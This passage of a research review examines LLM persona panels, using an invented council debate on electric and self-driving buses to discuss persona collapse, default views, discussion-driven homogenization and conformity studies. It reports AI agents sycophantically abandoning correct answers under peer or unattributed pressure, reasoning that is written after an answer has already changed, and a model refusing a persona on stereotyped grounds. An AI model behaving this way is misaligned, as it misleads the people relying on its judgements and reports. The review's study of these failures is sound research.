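| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model reproduced the human pattern. Seven of the eight clustered more than people do, and CoSER-Llama-8B gave the neutral answer 84% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her varied a lot, but almost all of that variation fell outside the human range. Xiao and colleagues call this failure persona collapse.

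The tension they report is that every model with a fidelity above 0.9 also had a trait gap above 6. They compare this with ordinary differences between groups of people, where even a gap of 2 counts as huge. That comparison is too harsh, because nobody forms such groups by trait score. If researchers sorted people into equal thirds by their scores on a trait that follows a bell curve, the fidelity would be about 0.94 and the gap between the top and bottom thirds about 4. The most faithful models had gaps of 7.7 to 13.7, so they still exaggerated the differences beyond what high fidelity requires.

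The evidence for a trade-off between fidelity and variety in general is weaker. The two models with the lowest fidelity, MiniMax-M2-Her and CoSER-Llama-8B, also had the lowest coverage, so ignoring the persona evidently does not make a population vary more in the way humans do.

Extra training for role-play didn't solve the problem either. It reduced coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 in one model and from 0.64 to 0.56 in another. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 also helped little. This does not contradict the advice to add a fourth and fifth persona to the bus panel, since the smallest population tested was already ten times the size of a five-persona panel.

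On the moral dilemmas, the task closest to an ethicist's work, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. This looks like a strong pull toward the models' default views, but the researchers had told each persona to judge as an impartial outside observer, which probably suppressed differences. They had no human answers to these dilemmas, so nobody knows how much politics should have mattered. They also did not test the GPT, Claude and Gemini models that many organisations would use for a panel.

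### Experts who agree too much

A study of professional philosophers gives more direct evidence that models flatten differences among experts. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. Positions on different questions were much more strongly correlated in the simulated answers, which produced a consensus that does not exist in the profession. This happened partly because the models treated specialists in the same area as sharing the same views. A model that plays "an ethicist" this way will probably give something like the average ethicist's views and leave out the disputes that divide the field.

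Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) are more optimistic in *Can Machines Philosophize?*. They built personas of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science and had them rate 30 statements, such as whether electrons exist independently of our theories. The average answers differed from the human ones by only a few percent, but the personas' positions were significantly more coherent than those of the real experts. Accurate averages are useful for learning what a profession thinks overall, but a panel also needs the disagreements, which an average hides.

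Simulated experts can also differ from one another without reproducing the disagreements among real experts. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), six human security experts gave widely differing answers to a survey. Models with matching expert personas differed from the humans just as much as from one another, and their answers looked more like noise than like distinct schools of thought.

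### The default lean on environmental questions

Default pull biases a panel only if the model has a default view on the topic, and most models have one on environmental questions. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models 17 questions from a survey of 2,552 Germans. Seven questions measured emotional concern, such as anger at missed climate targets, and ten measured what people think about the environment, such as whether everyone should accept a lower standard of living for its sake. Each set gives a score from 0 to 10.

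Without a role, 19 of the 31 models scored above the German average on both scales and four scored below it on both. The lean was moderate, since 22 models were within one standard deviation of the average. It had no clear relation to a model's size or country of origin.

The researchers then gave three of the models one-sentence professional roles, such as "You are the CFO of a large corporation." For each role, they calculated the distance from the model's answer without a role, $\sqrt{\Delta a^2 + \Delta c^2}$, where $\Delta a$ and $\Delta c$ are the changes on the two scales. The average distance over six roles was 2.03 for Grok 4.1, 1.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.28 for GPT-5.2. A distance of 1.28 is a change of about 0.9 points on each scale if both change equally.

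These averages combine roles with very different scores. An advocate at a campaigning organisation scored higher than the default on all three models, and an economically liberal politician tended to score lower. The chief financial officer and the startup founder scored closer to the default, though often somewhat below it.

On the bus panel, the sustainability analyst would probably move further in the direction the model already leans. A technologist that behaved like the startup founder would stay near the default, and nothing in the ethicist's persona would move it away on environmental matters. The council might then see three experts in favour of electric buses when all three are repeating the model's default opinion. Adding a finance director might not help much, because the chief financial officer role changed the answers so little. The lean applies only to the electric half of the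 plan, because the study did not ask about self-driving vehicles.

The models had to answer with a single number, so the experiment measured their stances but not their reasons. An agent in the finance role could raise serious objections about cost and still agree that climate change is worrying. A panel could therefore raise a good range of considerations even if its stances lean one way. A more pro-environmental view than the German average is also not in itself a mistake.

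Spelling out an attitude worked only partly. The researchers described five groups found in the German population, including one that considers fear of climate change exaggerated. The models' answers differed from the real groups' positions by about two points on average. Descriptions of the two groups most opposed to environmental policy lowered the models' scores for emotional concern, but not always their other score. A pull toward the models' default view would produce these results, although the average difference alone doesn't show whether the answers erred in that direction.

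A user's job can also shift the answers. When the prompt gave the role to the user ("I am" instead of "You are"), Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers moved by 1.93, more than when the model was given the role. This is a reason for council staff to leave their own job titles out of the prompt.

A model's default view also influences its personas in tasks unrelated to the environment. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compared 12 combinations of model and persona in labelling utterances. Different personas on the same model produced more similar labels than the same persona on different models. Running the technologist, the analyst and the ethicist on three different models would therefore probably reduce the default they share, but the security survey shows that their differences would not necessarily reflect expertise.

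### Are professional roles safer than demographic ones?

Expert panels might avoid much of this trouble if they define agents by profession rather than race, gender or age. The evidence against demographic personas is fairly strong. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and found that models can misportray groups and flatten the differences within them. In Lutz, Sen and colleagues' *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), models' self-descriptions were more stereotyped and less varied when they played Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas than when they played personas from other ethnic groups.

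Professional personas mostly leave gender out of their answers. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) searched 12,800 replies from four such personas for a list of gendered terms, and 87.7% contained none. The terms appeared in 19.5% of the classical musician's replies but only 2.0% of the financial adviser's. The search did not separate terms describing the persona from terms describing someone else, so the musician may have talked about more people.

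Irrelevant personal details can also make a model less accurate. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks with correct answers. Expert labels usually helped or made no significant difference, but adding a name or a favourite colour sometimes lowered accuracy, by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Naming the experts on a panel brings no benefit that would justify this risk. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya and Singla, 2026) found that personas became less distinct as their descriptions grew more complex, which fits Yao's finding that demographic details can narrow the range.

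The first argument against professional roles is that models add skewed demographics when they invent a professional. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models generate more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 American occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, and GPT-4 did so for 99%. Averaged over occupations and models, the share of white workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low, while Hispanic and Asian workers were overrepresented. In GPT-4's profiles, Black workers appeared mainly in a few jobs, including bus driver.

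Some of these choices contradict the usual stereotype. For example, Gemini's engineer personas overrepresent women, who make up 78% of them but 15% of American engineers.

The prompt in that experiment required the models to give every profile a gender and an ethnicity, so the results do not show that an agent told only "You are a transport technologist" speaks as a man or a woman. The rarity of gendered terms suggests that it often speaks as neither. The risk is greater when a model writes the council's personas. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave models only the answers to a personality test, and the personas they wrote included religions and political views. None of the personas were Muslim or Jewish. Most were centrist or progressive, although two Llama models made 33% and 43% of theirs conservative.

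Occupations also carry stereotypes. The ten people GPT-4o invented for *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) all had office jobs in technology, business or management, and many had hobbies that resembled their work, though ten is a tiny sample. A model in Xiao and colleagues' experiment refused to play an anxious, disagreeable accountant, partly on the grounds that such a temperament "might not align with a stable accounting career". The refusal also cited the accountant's lack of education, which is a more reasonable objection.

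None of these studies used the same test of caricature on both professional and demographic personas, so the claim that professions are safer is only partly tested. A bare professional label probably does reduce stereotypes about social groups. But it does little to prevent the problem that Shi and Haupt found with philosophers, where the label stands for a consensus that real philosophers don't share.

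The council could respond by leaving out names and demographics and specifying how the ethicists disagree. One persona could instruct its agent to weigh expected deaths and injuries under each option, and another could instruct its agent to treat the consent of pedestrians and drivers as a condition that no benefit can override. Either agent could still support or oppose the plan. No experiment described here has tested such a pair, but the instructions at least give the model a basis for writing two different ethicists.

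## What discussion does to the range and balance of views

The agents on a panel usually hold more similar views at the end of a discussion than at the start. The discussion doesn't cause all of that change, because a model's answer also drifts when the model repeatedly rewrites it alone. Measuring the discussion's effect therefore requires a comparison run without discussion.

### Stance variance and the solo reference

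Homogenization appears as a fall over the rounds in stance variance, which measures the spread of views. The solo reference is a control run in which the same agents start from the same first answers and reply for the same number of rounds, but each reads only its own previous text. Any variance lost in this run comes from the model and its prompts, so the extra loss in the group comes from the discussion.

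Suppose that in one run of the bus panel the technologist starts strongly in favour, the analyst moderately against, and the ethicist leaning against.

| | Technologist | Analyst | Ethicist | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | +1 | -2/3 | -1/3 | 14/27 (0.52) |
| After group discussion | +2/3 | +1/3 | 0 | 2/27 (0.07) |
| Same agents alone | +2/3 | -2/3 | -1/3 | 26/81 (0.32) |

The first stances average 0, so their variance is $(1 + \tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9})/3 = \tfrac{14}{27}$. After the discussion it is 2/27, which is 86% lower. The last row lets the council separate the discussion's effect from changes that happen without it. The technologist softens even when working alone, which lowers the solo variance to 26/81. Of the total fall of 36/81, 16/81 would therefore have happened anyway, and the discussion accounts for the other 20/81 (about 0.25).

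### An experiment with 25 agents

Fadel and colleagues made this comparison with 25 agents in eight roles: nurse, accountant, factory worker, teacher, shop owner, civil servant, social worker and retiree. The agents discussed one of four contested topics (abortion, climate policy, immigration, or whether politics should move left) for ten rounds. Twelve agents started in favour, twelve against and one neutral. All 25 ran on the same small open model, either Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B.

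In each round, an agent wrote a stance label, a confidence score and two or three sentences of reasoning, and the others received only the reasoning. A separate model, Gemma-2-9B, then placed the reasoning on a seven-point scale without knowing the agent's role or stance label.

The researchers used three networks. In the fully connected one, every agent read the other 24. In the "small world" network, each agent read about six others, mostly neighbours on a ring, with a few long-range links. The third had two communities, with many links within each and few between them. Three models, four topics, three random set-ups and three networks make 108 group runs, which the researchers compared with 36 solo runs. Each solo run had the same first-round texts as its corresponding group runs, so any difference arose from round 2 onwards.

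| Condition | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 10 | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% |
| Fully connected | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% |
| Small world | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two communities | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% |

Groups ended with less varied views than their solo reference in 98 of the 108 runs. The fully connected network, which is the closest to an ordinary panel, lost the most variety. Its agents also read about four times as many texts as those in the other networks, so the result doesn't show that its structure caused the greater loss. The only clear difference between networks was between this one and the small-world network, and it was no longer significant when the researchers used the agents' own stance labels.

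### When the loss happens

Between 62% and 69% of the groups' fall by round 10 had already happened by round 2. Fadel and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants independent judgements should collect them before the agents read one another's contributions.

The advice is sound, but an early drop also occurred without discussion. Scores for agents working alone fell from 0.573 to 0.315 between rounds 1 and 2, then stayed almost level. The percentages imply that the groups scored roughly 0.25 to 0.29 in round 2, only slightly below the solo agents. By round 10 the gap had grown to between 0.16 and 0.25. So only about a fifth of the loss that discussion adds had occurred by round 2, and the rest built up later.

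The early drop may be partly an effect of the prompts. In round 1, each agent had to match the strength of its wording to its assigned stance, and those with strong views were told to "argue forcefully and make no concessions". Later prompts left this out, so the agents were free to soften. A council can protect most of the range by keeping the first answers, and avoid much of the harm from discussion by stopping early. A later section describes three prompt strategies that Fadel and colleagues tested for slowing the loss.

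### Convergence without compromise

Convergence means only that stances move closer together. In a compromise, each side gives something up and the stances meet between the starting positions. For the bus panel, a compromise might be electric buses by 2030, with human drivers until the software works in snow.

In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side. In 21 of these, all 25 agents finished at the same extreme, strongly for or strongly against. In the simplest mathematical model of compromise, each agent repeatedly moves part of the way towards the average of the stances it reads, so a group with as many agents for as against should finish near neutral.

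The groups also became more extreme. The average distance from neutral started at 0.70, then rose to 0.78 in the groups and fell to 0.60 in the solo runs. The agents had started evenly split on a question with no correct answer, but a reader who saw 25 agents firmly agree might think they had reached that view through careful argument.

In the invented bus panel, by contrast, the agents become more moderate, but their average still moves from 0 to +1/3. Equal averaging would have left it at 0, so even this mild result reflects more than compromise.

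### Drift towards the model's own view

One possible explanation is that the model's default view draws every agent toward it throughout the discussion. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of this. They had Republican and Democratic agents, running mainly on GPT-3.5, discuss gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent received only the instruction "You are an American", and its answers served as the model's default view. After each round, all three agents rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

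The default agent barely moved, and the partisans moved towards it. On the three topics where it leaned towards the Democratic view, the Republican moved much further than the Democrat. The partisans met near the middle only where the default agent leaned to neither side. The drift continued when the researchers removed the default agent. It also appeared when Republicans talked only to other Republicans, whereas people in like-minded groups tend to become more extreme.

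In the most convincing test, Taubenfeld and colleagues kept the personas the same but trained the model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers written by a Republican agent, and then reran the debates. The default agent and both partisans shifted in the Republican direction. But every debate had at least two agents, so the researchers could not tell how far each agent would have drifted alone.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, wrote such a pull into the averaging model. In their version, agent $i$ updates its opinion $x_i$ from round $k$ to the next by

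$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + \alpha \sum_{j \in N(i)} \big(x_j(k) - x_i(k)\big) + \beta_i\big(b_i - x_i(k)\big),$$

where $N(i)$ is here the set of other agents whose answers it reads. The term with $\alpha$ moves the agent towards them. The term with $\beta_i$ moves it towards a hidden anchor $b_i$, the belief that the model itself brings to the question. With $\beta_i = 0$, only averaging remains.

Suppose all three bus agents share an anchor of +2/3 and a pull of 1/3 toward it, and each reads both of the others. The pulls between agents cancel out in the group's average, but the pull toward the shared anchor raises that average from 0 to 0.22, 0.37 and 0.47 over three rounds, even if no agent wins an argument.

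Pokharel and Dantu tested the anchor model on medical diagnosis, in which three agents named likely diseases and gave a probability for each. The probability of the correct disease sometimes rose above the highest value any agent had started with, which averaging cannot produce. For Llama-3.1-70B, the anchor model explained 44% of the variation in the agents' steps in runs not used to fit it, compared with about 5% for averaging. It did no better than averaging for Qwen3-32B and much worse for gpt-oss-20b.

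A fixed anchor doesn't fully explain the results of Fadel and colleagues either. Agents working alone should settle at their own anchors, and discussion should then draw them towards the middle of those anchors. But the groups ended further from neutral than the solo agents. Something in the exchange seems to push agents away from neutral once one side is ahead. The researchers did not identify what it is or compare the final stances with each model's default view.

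### Where agents do compromise

Agents can also compromise too readily. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four agents problems with correct answers and let them talk for four rounds. In one task, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and one agent had the reasoning behind the official ranking. The teams did worse than that agent alone, even when the prompt named it as the expert. In the conversations, the agents averaged expert and non-expert views, more so in larger teams. On five difficult benchmarks, where the members were different models, teams scored 6% to 41% below their best member.

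Agents can easily compromise on a ranking, for example by moving an item up two places. Pappu and colleagues also did not assign opposing sides. These differences may explain why their agents settled on intermediate positions while those of Fadel and colleagues mostly ended up on one side. Either outcome could lead the bus panel to a wrong conclusion. If the analyst has correctly calculated that the local grid cancels most of the savings, compromising with two agents who have not done the calculation makes the panel's conclusion less accurate.

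### From stances to reasons

The experiment by Fadel and colleagues is a limited guide to expert panels. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The personas were people with ordinary occupations and assigned stances, some far from any the model would have chosen. The bus panel's stances come from the model itself, so they may start closer to its own views and have less room to move toward them. Thirteen of the 25 agents were also told to favour information that supported their beliefs, and no run tested them without that instruction.

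One author labelled 1,473 texts to check the scoring model. The author and the model chose the same label in 62% of cases and were at most one step apart in 93%. When they disagreed, the model usually rated the text as more extreme. This probably did not create the main result, because groups also lost more than solo agents in 98 of 108 runs when measured by the agents' own labels.

More importantly, the experiment measured only stances, and agents that agree on a stance may still raise a good range of reasons.

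Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked the content of discussions between larger models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5). They had a model split 1,044 news stories and 710 moral dilemmas into short factual statements and mark those that could change a reader's judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and a yes-or-no stance. After each of three rounds, another model checked which facts still appeared in any agent's answer.

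The groups lost between 22% and 72% of the important facts, depending on the model, the material and which agents read which others. On news stories where every agent read all the others, the loss was 68% for GPT-4.1, 35% for Gemini 3 and 28% for Qwen 3.5. GPT-4.1 agents that answered for three rounds without interacting lost 19%, so most of the 68% loss came from the discussion. The facts the groups kept were more general than the ones they lost. In the bus debate, a group might keep "the grid burns a lot of coal" but lose the figure for 2030.

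Stances converged over the same rounds. When Wan and colleagues told the agents to be stubborn, their stances stayed much more varied, but the facts disappeared about as fast as before. A panel whose members still disagree in the last round may therefore have lost many of the facts relevant to their disagreement.

The measure counts only the facts that agents repeat in the latest round. A fact that nobody repeats stays in the transcript, and agents sensibly leave some facts out to be concise. But the loss matters if the council reads only the final answers. GPT-5 judged that the facts still present after three rounds supported a misleading account of the issue in 58% of the news cases and 65% of the dilemmas.

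Wan and colleagues also compared each group's final majority with the answer the model gave when asked directly. The two matched in 59% to 76% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance, since there were only two possible answers. The model's default answer evidently influences the result, but the starting facts and stances could also matter.

### What discussion can add

However, some evidence suggests that discussion can bring out material that separate answers miss. In Yao's experiment, described earlier, discussions and separate interviews produced largely different opinions. *The Virtual Roundtable* (Dorn, Khan and Mumford, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which 13 personas, including a busy working parent, a foodie and an accessibility advocate, thought of uses for AI glasses. Each persona writes private thoughts and public comments, and cites the earlier contributions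 that influenced them, so every idea can be traced back to the ones that led to it.

The most popular idea in their example began as the tech enthusiast's plan to divide computing between the glasses and the cloud to save battery life. The homebody, the retiree and the travel enthusiast objected that they wanted privacy and a device that worked offline. The tech enthusiast then proposed glasses that do all their processing on the device. A council is meant to produce this kind of exchange, in which an objection from one perspective changes a proposal from another.

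Dorn and colleagues then ran 34 sessions with between 0 and 25 minutes of discussion before the personas submitted ideas. With more discussion, the longest chain of influences behind an average idea grew from 10.8 to 70.7 steps, and the average share of the discussion's contributions in an idea's family tree rose from 0% to 83%. But the average distance between the ideas, a measure of their variety, hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the choice of personas determines how varied the ideas are.

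These numbers probably make the discussion look better than it was. A longer session contains more comments to cite, so the chains would grow even if the comments had little effect. The citations are also the agents' own accounts of what influenced them. The system turns a near-duplicate idea into a vote for the existing one, which helps keep the final list varied, so the flat result is weak evidence that discussion leaves the range of ideas intact.

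Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured the range of ideas in agents' research proposals in two ways and got opposite results. Within a session, the agents settled on a common direction over the rounds, but the details of their proposals became more varied. Across 50 sessions on the same topic, however, teams of experts from different fields produced the least varied final proposals. Their Vendi Score, the effective number of different ideas, was 4.65, compared with 8.08 for teams of early-career researchers. The expert teams' proposals scored higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88.

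When the agents worked as equals, senior personas produced more varied proposals than junior ones, so the researchers attribute the lower variety to expertise combined with hierarchy or fixed roles, not to expertise alone. The comparison across sessions suggests that if the council runs the same three experts ten times and gets the same plan each time, it learns something about its set-up but very little about whether the plan is good.

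Whether a group converges also depends on how varied its views are at the start. Flechtner found that model groups without survey-based personas began with about a third of the human range, and either stayed there or drifted slightly apart. The human assemblies converged by only about 6% of their starting distance, which corresponds very roughly to a 12% fall in variance because variance uses squared distances. In Fadel and colleagues' experiment, the groups' variance fell by 70% to 86%. The comparison is loose because one study used questionnaires and the other scored short texts, but people can evidently deliberate without giving up most of their differences.

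### Balance between the perspectives

The easiest part of balance to measure is speaking share, which is each agent's share of the total text. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), a study of people allocating money to charities, measures inequality as the variance in the number of turns each person takes. That variance is always zero on a panel where everyone speaks once per round, so word count is a better measure for the council.

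An agent's persona and position both affect the length of its messages. In Becker's news-summarizing task, legal experts wrote about 28 tokens (words or parts of words) per message and sports journalists about 46. Agents in a central position also tended to write more when the task was to produce a text. Long messages had a small advantage in summarizing, with a rank correlation of 0.17 between length and the number of agreeing agents. Most other tasks showed almost no advantage, but the summarizing result is relevant to policy panels because they end by writing a summary.

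When agents can choose whether to speak, an agent with something useful to add may stay silent. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) had agents discuss a logic puzzle and bid for the next turn on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 mean passing and 3 is an ordinary request. Agents with a good answer that most of the group did not share bid 2.23 on average, which was higher than the others' 1.85 but still below an ordinary request.

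Equal speaking time does not guarantee uptake, which means that other agents use a point in their own reasoning or proposals. In this invented result from the bus panel, all three agents write the same amount:

| Agent | Words written | Points that another agent used | Sentences in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologist | 300 | 3 of 4 | 5 |
| Analyst | 300 | 2 of 4 | 3 |
| Ethicist | 300 | 0 of 4 | 1 |

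This panel was balanced in word count, but the ethicist's contributions changed nothing. The yacht-fire teams had a similar problem, since their members knew which agent was the expert and still gave its knowledge too little weight. Likewise, in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an AI facilitator led human groups to share more information, but they were no more likely to choose the best option.

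The council could measure uptake with a family tree like the one Dorn and colleagues built, by counting how many of the ethicist's points appear among the sources of the other agents' later proposals. It should also read those proposals, because an agent can cite the ethicist and still recommend the same plan as before.

A perspective can also be lost at the last step, when the discussion is summarized. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had models summarize them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score 18 summarizing models, which tended to underrepresent minority views. The scores are rough, because the trained model's correlation with human ratings was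 only about 0.48, but the best general-purpose model's correlation was about 0.20.

Discussion can create a minority on a panel of three. The analyst, technologist and ethicist begin with one perspective each. If the analyst takes up the technologist's concern with sensors, the ethicist is outnumbered, and a summarizer is then likely to shorten the ethicist's part. If the summarizer receives only the last round, its input may not include the analyst's original point about coal. The council should therefore give it the first answers as well as the final ones.

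## Why agents give way to one another and to the user

Agents that read one another's answers usually end up with more similar answers than agents working alone. This can be what the council wants, as when the ethicist drops an objection because the technologist has dealt with it. To judge a changed answer, the council needs to know what caused the change.

### Four causes of a changed answer

Suppose the sustainability analyst opposes the bus plan because the local grid burns so much coal, and later supports it. Any of these exchanges could lead to the change:

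- **A good argument.** The technologist mentions that the city has a contract for wind power from 2028. The analyst recalculates the emissions and finds a large saving.
- **Uncertainty.** The analyst has no figures for the grid and would oppose the plan in only six out of ten attempts at the question. The technologist writes that the grid will be clean enough by 2030, and the analyst accepts this.
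- **Unwarranted agreement with peers.** The analyst has the figures and would oppose the plan every time. The other two agents write that they support it, without mentioning coal, and the analyst joins them.
- **Repetition.** The program asks the analyst the same question again and gets a different answer. Or the prompt contains the sentence "The plan will cut emissions" several times, with no named speaker, and the analyst adopts it.

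Sycophancy is agreement that the reasons offered do not justify, such as joining peers who have given no relevant reason. Accepting a good argument does not count. An agent that is unsure can sensibly defer to the technologist if the technologist knows the grid better, but deferring is much less sensible if both agents run on the same model and that model lacks the figures. If an answer changes only because the program repeats the question, the change is instability, because the prompt contains no view to agree with. A change that follows a repeated statement is harder to classify, because the agent moves towards a view but may not be doing so to please anyone.

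The causes also need different remedies. Data about the grid would help the uncertain analyst but not the one who gave way despite having it.

A debate transcript is a poor guide to why an agent changed its answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) stopped agents just after they had read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. When debate changed an agent's answer on Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when the same agents reconsidered alone. Two other small models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Much of the reasoning in a debate therefore comes after the change it appears to explain. The change may still be warranted, since a good argument could also take effect at once. Showing Qwen only its peers' reasons moved its preference more than twice as far as showing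 it only their answers.

### Separating uncertainty from sycophancy

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, introduced a test called MUSE that measures a model's uncertainty before anyone disagrees with it. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same ten-option question 100 times and record the share $\hat{p}(a)$ of answers that each option $a$ receives. (For GPT-5.4, the researchers used 50 repetitions to save money.)
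2. Compute the entropy, $H = -\sum_a \hat{p}(a)\log_2 \hat{p}(a)$. It is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 1 if it splits evenly between two. The uncertain analyst, with a split of six to four, would have an entropy of 0.97.
3. Ask the question again with only four of the options. After the model answers, suggest a wrong option that was not among the four, and let the model keep its answer or switch.

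Guo and colleagues tested seven models on medical, economics and business questions. They call a switched answer at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attribute the extra switches at higher entropy to uncertainty. The table gives the average share of questions on which the models switched.

| Questions | Certain ($H=0$) | Uncertain ($H>0$) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 31.3% |
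| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 26.6% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 12.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 19.2% |

Uncertainty makes models more likely to switch answers. On economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7.0% of the questions it was certain about and 77.2% of the others, while the rates for GPT-5.4 were 5.5% and 21.9%. But leaving out the uncertain questions lowers the average rates by only two to three percentage points, so uncertainty does not explain most of the switching.

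"Pure sycophancy" is a doubtful name for the remainder, because the standard prompt was only "Consider this alternative option" and gave no user opinion for the model to flatter. The experiment also had no run that simply repeated the question, which would have shown how many switches were due to instability. Models did switch more often when the user claimed to believe the new answer, and generally more often still when the prompt attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Plausibility also mattered, since models gave way more often to wrong options that they had sometimes chosen themselves.

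### Repeated text without a speaker

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) added the missing comparison. They had six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from seven test sets, read an inserted block of text and answer again. They then counted how many initially correct answers became wrong.

| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers lost |
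|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to read carefully | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same assertion from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named peers in conversational language | 66.8% |
| The same assertion from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect appeared even when there was no peer to please. In a further test, two of the models also counted sources badly. A single wrong line with no speaker overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while six different named speakers overturned 62.7%. When the prompt introduced the repeated lines as an "unrelated random string", the rate was 52.0%, compared with 85% to 99% when it attributed them to a person, a database, an expert or a reference document. Hu and Qu conclude that the models treat the assertion as evidence and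 weight it by how credible its source seems.

A wrong answer inside a retrieved document overturned 80.4% of correct answers, so the effect does not require a hint from the user, though an unattributed line in a prompt may look like one. The small models and the multiple-choice format are more serious limits. In an open-ended version on two models, the unattributed assertion still had a strong effect, but presenting it as the view of an expert panel added only 2.1 points.

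A shared source could mislead the agents on the bus panel. If all three receive a vendor's brochure that calls self-driving buses "proven technology", each may repeat the phrase, and from the second round onward, every agent would read it several times. The agents would seem to confirm one another, although the brochure is their only evidence for the claim.

Larger tests found lower rates but the same general tendency. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), one wrong peer reversed 11.2% of correct answers to a broad knowledge test, averaged over 23 models, and four unanimous peers reversed 22.8%. A wrong peer was slightly more persuasive when it gave a one-line reason and less persuasive when it claimed to be certain. All the recent frontier models tested in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large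 Language Models* (2026) conformed, but mainly towards answers close to their own, and ten peers often had no more influence than five. An ethicist persona on such a model might resist "approve the plan" but accept a series of small concessions that lead to approval.

### Who the peers are

Expert personas label messages, and labels can change how much weight a message receives. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models answers from seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models adopted it in 13.3% of trials. The researchers then told each model that it belonged to a group and labelled the peers as members of that group or another. They divided the groups in three ways: AI versus human, the model's own family versus GPT models, and arbitrary blue versus green.

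Averaged over the three divisions, conformity rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they did not. The meaningless colours produced the largest fall, to 4.2%. These changes are modest, and asking the models to reason step by step removed most of them and lowered the baseline to 6.7%. Even so, an agent might discount a correct point from the other side if the panel's prompts divide the agents into "technical experts" and "community voices". This is a guess, because Soffer and colleagues did not test professions.

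The effect of an ally is less clear. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, but a single dissenter cut this conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues found no such benefit when a correct ally belonged to the majority's group, and conformity rose to 21.4% when the majority shared the model's group but the ally did not. *Conformity Mitigations*, which used no group labels, found that a correct dissenter reduced conformity by 7.5 points on the knowledge test, and attributes this to what the dissenter said. The two results are compatible if group labels interfere with how models use a dissenting argument, but no experiment here tested that directly.

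Batra and colleagues described a peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with either a strong or a poor record on similar questions. The record influenced all three models tested more than the title did, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Telling an agent "You are an ethicist" may therefore do little to make the other agents defer to it, particularly if the prompts never show that its earlier points were sound.

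Some models also respond to the social setting. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), five of six models gave way more often when the set-up included an evaluation. Psychologists distinguish normative conformity, which is yielding to gain acceptance, from informational conformity, which is yielding because others may know better. The models showed signs of both, so Hu and Qu's explanation in terms of evidence is probably incomplete.

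### Herding

When each agent can see what earlier agents chose, small individual concessions can add up. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. The new version used 13 models and 168,480 agents, each with a persona that included demographic details and musical tastes. Each agent picked four of 48 songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

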